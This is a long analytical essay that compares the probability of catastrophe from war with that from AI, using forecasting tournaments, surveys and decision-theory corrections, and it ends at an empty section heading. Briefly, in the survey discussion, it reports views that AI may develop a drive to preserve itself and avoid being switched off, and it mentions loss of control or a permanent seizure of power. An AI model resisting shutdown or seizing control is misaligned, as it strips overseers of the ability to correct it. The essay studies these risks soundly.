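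Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that conflict and four others: China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. If each accounted for a fifth of the 5%, the two conflicts that are clearly between great powers would account for 2%. That figure is probably a little low, because a war in Korea could draw in China and the United States.

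The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. These answers imply that about half of the total risk comes from futures in which China invades, since 25% of 10% is 2.5%. The experts gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and NATO by 2030, but thought it would triple the risk.

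The superforecasters' answers in the two studies don't fit together well. In 2022 they gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, which at a constant hazard is about 1.4% for 2024 to 2045. The superforecasters in the 2024 study gave 1% for 10 million deaths, a threshold about eighty times lower. The smaller disaster should have been more likely. Different people answered, and their view of the world may have changed in two years, but the mismatch also suggests that forecasts around 1% are imprecise, even from people with excellent records.

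Estimates for specific crises vary much more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million.

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) looked for the source of such differences. For the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, they brought together 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters in three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029 that had already killed 25 people each. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would cross each of six thresholds. The first two were a hundred more deaths and a nuclear alert, and later ones included the adversary's first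 use of a nuclear weapon in the region and then nuclear attacks on an American state. Participants could discuss the reasons for escalation but not reveal their estimates, so that nobody would copy anyone else's.

Kwong and colleagues found an extraordinary level of uncertainty, which they blame mainly on real disagreement about how escalation works. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a nuclear alert would come before or after the hundred deaths. As with Carlsmith's six steps, multiplying makes such disagreements look larger: six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while six at 10% each give one in a million. (The workshops also let participants add routes that skipped steps, which would narrow the gap.)

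Governments act on forecasts like these anyway. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022, American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russian troops withdrew before they were encircled, so we can't know whether 50% was a good estimate.

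### Surveys of AI researchers

Some surveys of AI experts report probabilities far above the tournament's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming that nobody took extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks in the study at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, about sixty times the 0.35% that AI experts in the tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

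Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. If AI disasters became rarer with size at the same rate as wars do in Clauset's power law, one that killed 800 times as many people would be about 35 times less likely, which would turn 21.5% into 0.6%. Nobody knows whether AI disasters follow that law, but the example shows that the different thresholds could explain most of the gap. The financial threshold is lower still; Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded it.

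The format may also have raised the estimates. Experts had to divide 100% among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea how to answer might give each level a similar share, which would put about 20% on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Combining the risks into one probability would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under two of them) and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 if they were independent.

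AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey of this kind, covering thousands of people who publish at a leading AI conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. That is good evidence that the worry is common among AI researchers, well beyond the small group who work on safety. But like the UN survey's percentages, the 40% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with a probability of war.

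Field's survey of 111 AI experts asked about beliefs instead of probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while others saw it as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. The same disagreement makes it hard to choose a reference class for AI.

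The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Across the whole group, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. It might, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, and a single survey can't show which came first. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

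### Turning many forecasts into one number

Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament and the 2024 nuclear study report medians. The two can differ greatly when forecasters disagree as much as they do about AI.

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 10.5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.005, 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. Multiplying all five and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds, *o*, of 0.0238. Converting back with *o*/(1 + *o*) gives a probability of 2.3%.

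| Five invented forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| The same, with 40% raised to 90% | 20.5% | 2% | 3.8% |
| The same as the first row, with 0.1% cut to one in a billion | 10.5% | 2% | 0.15% |
| Three people at 0.1%, two at 20% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Two people at 0.1%, three at 20% | 12% | 20% | 2.7% |
| Nuclear war: 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% | 4.6% | 4% | 3.5% |

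One very high forecast can dominate the mean. Early in the 2022 tournament, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. Even if the other 87 had all said zero, the mean would have been 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the group's final median of one in a million. But the mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the correct model and has no idea which. If each of the five people in the first row is equally likely to be right, the chance of a catastrophe is 10.5%, which is the number to use in calculating an expected loss.

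The median protects against cranks and typing errors by leaving out how worried the most worried people are. The top two forecasts in the first row could both rise to 99% without changing the median. It is least useful when a group splits into two camps. In the fourth and fifth rows, one person changing sides moves the median from 0.1% to 20%.

If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the geometric mean of those odds doubles too, which is not generally true of the odds implied by the mean probability. But one extremely confident sceptic can pull the geometric mean down almost without limit, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. In the tournament, seven of 163 people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear weapons.

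The choice of method can reverse the ranking. In the table, nuclear war ranks above AI by the median (4% to 2%) and by the geometric mean of odds, but AI ranks first by the mean (10.5% to 4.6%) because the AI forecasts are more spread out. The example is invented, but the Forecasting Research Institute did find more disagreement about AI than about nuclear weapons. The tournament's medians may therefore make AI look less dangerous, relative to nuclear war, than the means of the same forecasts would. Comparing a mean for AI with a median for war would have the opposite effect.

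### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute examined forecasts for three tests of language models and for the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

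| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These results favour the experts, whose average probability for the four outcomes was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the questions are independent. They all depend on how fast AI was improving, so the averages are probably a better guide to how strongly the results favour the experts.

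The experts were not better forecasters in general. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast technological change.

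Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster did better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason to prefer pooled forecasts to any one person's, at least for short-run questions.

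The institute also found no significant correlation between how well people did on these questions and how worried they were about any of the long-term risks. Neither the sceptics nor the worried forecasters can therefore dismiss the other group as poor predictors.

Short-run results are even less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and a group of specialists in existential risk gave 3.3%. No such attack happened, but that outcome was only 1.02 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one (98.5% divided by 96.7%). Older surveys have the same problem. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None occurred, but even if 20% was the correct probability, there was an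 80% chance of no attack.

The AI results show that the superforecasters' timelines for powerful AI were too long, but not who is right about whether people could contain it. Containment was the superforecasters' biggest disagreement with Carlsmith when they reviewed his argument.

### Who takes part, and who is pessimistic

As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, people's beliefs about AI affect whether they work on it, so safety researchers will report a great deal of worry in surveys whatever the true risk. In Field's survey, safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that people overstate the catastrophic risks, with an average agreement of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But no group of AI experts is free of this problem, and industry is affected too because people who are frightened of AI may prefer not to build it.

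The tournament partly tests whether worry drew people into the nuclear field. If it did, nuclear experts should be more pessimistic about nuclear weapons than other experts are. Their median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, the same as the median of 45 experts from other fields. For extinction, the nuclear experts gave 0.55%, the experts from other fields 0.19% and the specialists in existential risk 0.7%. These forecasts give little sign that selection into the field inflated the 8%, although a sample of 13 nuclear experts is too small to be strong evidence.

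The institute may also have attracted an unusual set of experts. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The work was demanding, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers might be unusually open to strange ideas. If so, they might also find arguments for a high risk from AI more convincing, though nobody tested this.

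The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks as well. These risks have partly different causes, so some of the pattern probably reflects temperament, or how people use small probabilities. (Someone who expects governments to handle every crisis badly would have a real reason to be pessimistic about all of them.)

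This causes less trouble for a comparison than for a single estimate. If a gloomy forecaster triples every risk, true chances of 2% for AI and 4% for war become 6% and 12%. Both forecasts are wrong, but their ratio is correct. If the gloomy forecaster is asked only about AI and an accurate one only about war, the figures are 6% and 4%, which puts the two dangers in the wrong order. So a comparison should use forecasts of both dangers from the same people where possible. The superforecasters estimated both, but the 12% comes from AI experts and the 8% from nuclear experts.

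The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's temperament does. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. People rarely see percentages far below 1%, but "one in a million" is a familiar phrase. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate tenfold, so the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% for nuclear extinction should be trusted much less than its two significant digits imply.

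### Why the two sides did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters hardly moved either side, even though participants could earn money by being persuasive. If the two groups had disagreed only because they knew different things, sharing their evidence should have brought them closer together. Karger and colleagues think participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

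The format may have been part of the problem. Several participants said they had to debate in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and replies sometimes took more than a week. One wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements properly.

The institute later ran the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why, but the two groups still ended up at 20% and 0.12%. One explanation for why such gaps last comes from the tournament, where the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides think an event in the next few years is about equally likely, seeing it happen gives neither side a reason to change its forecast of the long-run risk.

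The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters by the same measure put it at 1.82%. Hadshar gives a good reason to be cautious about these figures. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. That skill is different from being able to predict what AI will do. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

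For nuclear weapons, the tournament's forecasts of 4% and 8% fall well inside the 2% to 13% range that past wars suggest, which is a modest reason to favour the middle of that range over either end. For AI, the forecasts of 2% and 12% both fall in the lower part of the 1% to 40% range. They are some evidence against the highest figures, but the 2% should be corrected upward because the superforecasters who gave it expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has. How far to correct it is a matter of judgement. If it were doubled, the superforecasters would rate AI and nuclear weapons about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

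## Combining rival estimates into figures that can be compared

Doubling one forecast can close the gap between the estimated risks from AI and nuclear weapons, so a comparison that uses one estimate for each danger will mostly reflect who chose the estimates. A safer method is to combine the credible estimates for each danger into a single distribution for that danger, which shows the possible probabilities and how much weight each deserves. Some estimates need correcting first, because very low ones usually ignore the chance that the argument behind them is wrong, and extreme ones in either direction tend to contain the most error.

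### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the study's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of the catastrophe if it does, this comes to

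P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times the study's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the second term. If the study's authors improved their calculation and got one in a trillion instead, the answer would hardly change.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. It can be in the model, as when the designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of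 lithium. It can also be in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In 1999 physicists calculated that a new particle collider in the United States had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The argument did have a gap, because it ignored the same survival bias that may affect the record of wars. But when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, the upper limit on the risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument does not show that the thing is dangerous, so a high estimate of this chance needs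 separate justification.

The formula matters most for the lowest estimates of extinction from war. The median of the hundred curves fitted to past war deaths implies a chance of about one in 200 billion by 2100. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that those curves don't apply to a war with nuclear weapons, and uses Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war in that case, the total is 0.01%. With a 50% chance, it is 0.05%. In both cases the original figure is too small to affect the total. This doesn't justify adopting Clare's 1% instead, because he also extrapolated from past war deaths, so the same flaw would probably affect his estimate too.

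Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, the formula lowers very high estimates. Someone who finds an argument for a 95% chance of disaster from AI convincing, but allows a 30% chance that it is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, should put the overall risk at 68%.

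A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate that is not extremely close to 0% or 100%. A 1% chance that Carlsmith's argument is flawed would leave his 5% estimate between 4.95% and 5.95%. But the chance that a six-step argument about an unprecedented technology contains an error is far more than 1%. If it is 50%, the combined estimate is 3% for someone who would put the risk at 1% without the argument, and 12.5% for someone who would put it at 20%.

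Another objection is that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper, in which they had raised an example risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety studies at face value, the risk would still be about one in ten million.

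The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. One such argument against extinction from nuclear war is that many people live far from any likely target, which doesn't depend on curves fitted to old wars. The hope that people would contain a misaligned AI has less independent support, because most reasons for it assume people would notice the problem in time.

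### Why a wide range raises the average

Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that a danger's true probability is 0.1% and a one in ten chance that it is 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the world faced a thousand separate dangers like this, about 21 of them would happen. Someone who used the median would expect only one, so we have to use the mean to calculate expected losses.

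The gap grows quickly as the range widens. A common choice for a quantity that could be wrong by large factors is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Being ten times too high is then as likely as being ten times too low. If the range that holds 90% of the distribution runs from the median divided by *k* to the median multiplied by *k*, then

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(k) / 1.645

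For *k* = 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. The table compares this with a flat distribution, in which every power of ten within a fixed range is equally likely.

| 90% of the distribution is within | Mean ÷ median, lognormal | Mean ÷ median, flat on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 3 of the median | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| a factor of 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| a factor of 100 | 50 | 16 |

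The shape of the distribution hardly matters when the range is narrow, but when the top of the 90% range is 100 times the bottom, two distributions with the same median and the same range can have means that differ threefold. If the tails are slightly fatter than the lognormal's, the mean can even be infinite, which makes no sense for a probability.

No probability can exceed 100%, which limits the effect. If the median is 1% and the 90% range extends a factor of 100 either side, the uncapped mean is 50%, but a twentieth of the distribution lies above 100%. Counting that twentieth as exactly 100% lowers the mean to about 11%. The highest tenth of the distribution still supplies around 70% of the mean, and it is usually the part with the least evidence.

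Wide disagreement about AI therefore raises the expected risk, as long as the high estimates deserve some weight. If those estimates come from mistakes, the mean will exaggerate the danger, and we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether they do.

### Pulling noisy estimates back

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* that a rough estimate should count for less than a well-grounded one, even if it is no more likely to be too high than too low. This means starting from a prior and moving towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

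In one of his examples, the prior for the value of an action is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a new estimate of *X* has a standard error of *X*. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), so an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01. The larger estimate gives the smaller adjusted value only because the example assumes that the error grows with the estimate.

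For small probabilities it is easier to do this with powers of ten. If the prior is 10^p with a spread of *a* powers of ten, and the estimate is 10^e with a spread of *b*, the combined exponent is

m = (p/a² + e/b²) ÷ (1/a² + 1/b²)

If a prior of 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) and an estimate of 10⁻¹ (10%) are equally uncertain, combining them gives a result halfway between the exponents, at 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.3%. If the estimate's spread is twice the prior's, the result is 0.04%, and if it is half the prior's, 2.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how reliable the estimate is, which people often don't state.

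The 0.3% is also only a median. If the prior and the estimate each have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.7 powers of ten and a mean of 1.2%. Using the median to calculate the expected loss would therefore understate it by a factor of four. Using the mean of the original estimate, without first shrinking that estimate toward the prior, would overstate it.

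Choosing between options makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all really worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the three will still be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks the best-looking option should expect disappointment. The effect is smaller when the options really do differ a lot. (In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they reported that a mistake in their simulation had produced wrong numbers for that case, though the general pattern held. It is a fair example of the errors that Ord and colleagues describe.)

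The same thing happens with a list of dangers. If ten dangers each have a true risk of 1%, and estimates of them are typically out by a factor of three, the highest estimate will usually be about 5%. Many people came to worry about AI by comparing it with dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics, and choosing it because its estimates were among the highest, so some of its lead is probably error. The curse should affect AI more than war, because the estimates for AI are noisier.

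The lowest of many estimates is probably too low, for the same reason that the highest is probably too high, so a company that commissions five safety studies and publishes the most reassuring one will understate the risk. The hundred or so curves fitted to past wars include some that put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, and these are as suspect as those that put it above 1% a year.

### Who chooses the prior

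Shrinkage can't settle the argument about AI, because the two sides start from different priors. Comparing AI with a hundred earlier technologies gave a prior of 0.5%, comparing it with twenty gave 2.4%, and comparing it with a more intelligent species gave 75%. If each of these is as uncertain as Carlsmith's 5%, averaging it with his estimate gives 1.6%, 3.5% or 28%. The averages use the logarithm of the odds, because powers of ten work badly for probabilities near 1. Most of the disagreement about whether AI is a tool or an agent remains.

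One way to avoid choosing a prior is to estimate it from the data. Someone with estimates for two hundred charities can see how much they vary and work out how much of the variation is likely to be error. Smith and Winkler recommend such a method, called a hierarchical model, and a paper published a year later also used one, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This works for charities or drug trials, where there are many similar cases, but it can't do much for a comparison of two dangers, one of which has never happened.

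Another risk is shrinking the same estimate twice. Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate and adjust it, so their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe already contains a prior. Pulling it towards 0.5% would count the history of technology twice. A power law fitted to wars, by contrast, does not account for the fact that humanity has survived so far or that leaders want to stay alive. Shrinkage is mainly appropriate for such raw calculations and for arguments whose authors admit that they did not start from a base rate.

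Karnofsky's argument appeals to people who worry about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this worry does not apply to AI risk, because the probabilities people claim for it are far from tiny. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned before its 1986 launch that it might be unsafe. Like people estimating AI risk, the engineers had no large set of trials to draw on, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch. Cost-benefit analysis often has to use contested probabilities that experts have drawn from qualitative evidence.

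A sceptic who disputes the claimed probabilities would need a very low prior, held with great confidence, to shrink a claim of 10% to something tiny. With a prior of 0.01% and equal uncertainty, the 10% claim still left a mean of 1.2%, which is high enough to matter for a danger on this scale. It is most useful to state the prior and also show the result with someone else's, because a conclusion that holds for both 0.5% and 75% is much stronger than one that depends on a particular choice.

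### A comparison to 2100

With these corrections, war and AI can be compared in one table at two levels of severity: the death of a tenth of humanity and an existential catastrophe.

The middle of each distribution comes from the 2022 tournament, and the lowest and highest estimates come from other sources. All the estimates appear here before any correction.

| Input | War | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A tenth of humanity dies** | | |
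| Lowest estimate | 0.0003% (curves fitted to past war deaths) | 0.5% (a hundred earlier technologies) |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% |
| Experts in the field | 8% | 12% |
| Highest estimate | 13% (power law, varied within its error) | 40% (Carlsmith's upper figure) |
| **Existential catastrophe** | | |
| Lowest estimate | Almost zero (the same curves) | 0.0005% (Fodor) |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 0.074% | 0.38% |
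| Experts in the field, extinction only | 0.55% | 3% |
| Highest estimate | 2% (80,000 Hours, upper figure) | 40% (Carlsmith's upper figure) |

Fodor's figure, which covers the period to 2120, is the lowest of the earlier forecasts that Hadshar lists. Carlsmith's 40% covers the period to 2070 and is for a permanent loss of human power. Using it in the upper half of the table therefore assumes that such a loss would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

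**Low and high figures.** The curse suggests that the lowest and highest estimates are both too extreme, so each gets only a 50% chance of being right. If the lowest is wrong, the superforecasters' figure replaces it, and if the highest is wrong, the experts' figure does. This is the flawed-argument formula, with the same 50% for both dangers. For war at the first level, the low figure is 0.5 × 0.0003% + 0.5 × 4%, or about 2%, and the high figure is 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 8%, or about 11%.

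The central figures use the geometric mean of the superforecasters' and experts' odds, so that neither group dominates. Doubling the superforecasters' AI forecast before taking the mean corrects for how fast AI has progressed since 2022. At the first level, this gives 5.7% for war and 7.2% for AI.

The AI and nuclear questions both covered more than the dangers compared here. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the estimates, so the central figures at the first level subtract an assumed sixth from each. But the nuclear question excluded biological weapons. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Adding a quarter of that to account for their use in a great-power war brings the figure for war to 5%, compared with 6% for AI.

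**From extinction to existential catastrophe.** Doubling the tournament's extinction figures for both dangers allows for unrecoverable collapse and a permanent seizure of power. This probably overstates the risk from war and understates the risk from AI, where such a seizure is a central fear.

The last column gives means calculated from the width of a lognormal distribution's 90% range, with the low and high figures taken as the ends of that range. The low and high figures are not measured percentiles, so the means are rougher than the rest of the table.

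| Outcome by 2100 | Low | Central | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War kills a tenth of humanity | 2%* | 5%* | 11% | 6% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | 1%* | 6%* | 26% | 10% |
| War causes an existential catastrophe | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.4% | 3% | 23% | 6% |

\* The order of war and AI in this column depends on one contested input.

That input is the correction for the speed of AI progress. Without it, the central figure for AI at the first level falls to 4%, below war's 5%. Including it in the low column would raise the figure for AI from 1% to 2.4%, above war's 2%. So any claim that one of these dangers is clearly more likely to kill a tenth of humanity depends on a view about how far to correct one group's 2022 forecasts.

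The means are a little more robust. Dropping the correction puts AI at 7% and war at 6%. Keeping it but replacing Carlsmith's 40% with the experts' 12% puts AI at 8%. With both changes, the two risks are equal. AI's lead in the means column therefore comes partly from the high estimates, and the central column is the better guide for anyone who considers those estimates worthless.

Other forecasts suggest that 6% may be slightly too high for AI. Hadshar cites two estimates for the period to 2100, a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than a tenth and a 5% estimate from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for superintelligent AI killing a billion people. Because the tournament's participants had seen earlier estimates, these two are not independent enough of it to change the table much, but they do not support a central figure far above 6%.

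AI ranks first for existential catastrophe in every column, and no single correction reverses that. If we leave out both doublings for AI but keep the one for war, AI's central figure falls to 1.1%, still more than twice war's 0.4%. People who estimated both dangers also put AI first. Ord gave AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1%, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave 5% and 1% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute collected earlier estimates for nuclear war that run from 0.005% to 1.58%, and the highest is about half the central figure for AI.

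The order can still reverse for someone who accepts both the low column for AI and the high column for war. War then comes first at both levels, by 11% to 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity and by 1.6% to 0.4% for existential catastrophe. This combination is unusual, since people who are gloomy about one danger tend to be gloomy about the other. But a historian who thinks that deterrence is failing and that AI is an ordinary technology could hold it without contradiction.

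## Deciding when the probabilities remain in dispute

A historian who thinks deterrence is failing and an engineer who expects people to lose control of AI could study the same tables and still rank the two dangers differently. A government that funds work on both can't wait for them to agree. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. Most of the cautious ones don't favour work on war, even though it is the better-understood danger.

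### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a bet on two urns like Keynes's. Each urn contains a total of 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they bet on red or black.

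No set of probabilities fits a preference for the known urn for both red and black. Someone who prefers it for red seems to believe that the other urn contains fewer than 50 red balls. That urn would then contain more than 50 black balls, so they should prefer it for black. Many people stick to the known urn even when it has only 49 balls of their colour. Seeing a sample of two red and two black balls from the unknown urn makes them less reluctant to use it, but they will still pay less for a draw from it than for one from the known urn.

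Ellsberg called what these people were avoiding "ambiguity". He expected it to be high where evidence is thin or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely. By that test, AI risk is more ambiguous than the risk of war. A preference for known odds might therefore favor working on war, but that preference may not extend to losses. Ellsberg's urns offered a chance to win money, and in some later experiments, people who stood to lose money mostly preferred the unknown odds.

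### Is it a mistake to prefer known odds?

These choices break a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who follows this principle and a few others acts as if they assigned a probability to every event. Yet when Ellsberg showed people that they had broken the principle, many, including Savage, stood by their choices.

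A critic might say that the best estimate already includes the worst possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that they would trust their best estimate when betting pennies. But when the stakes are high and the estimate rests on very little evidence, this person would also want to know how badly things could reasonably go.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that such choices seem reasonable only because people make them one at a time. Another of Ellsberg's urns, for example, contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose you draw a ball and win if it is yellow, and you can add either red or black as a second winning colour. A cautious person adds black, because exactly 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

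Suppose someone will tell you whether the ball is yellow before you choose. If it isn't, the same caution leads you to pick red, because there are certainly 30 red balls and may be no black ones. Your winning colours would then be red and yellow, which might cover only 30 of the 90 balls. Knowing this in advance, you would pay not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to avoid free, relevant information. They also show that people who make Ellsberg's choices may have to let money they have already spent affect what they do next.

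They suggest that people who avoid unknown odds are applying a useful habit in the wrong setting. Someone who offers you a bet on an urn you can't inspect may have rigged it, so suspicion makes sense. It sometimes makes sense for estimates of catastrophic risk too, since some come from people with a stake in the answer. But it is better to correct a biased estimate than to avoid unknown odds in general. The objection about information is serious for governments, which decide repeatedly as evidence comes in. However, it doesn't supply a probability that both the historian and the engineer would accept, so it is still worth checking whether the decision rules lead to the same choice.

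### Five rules and one choice

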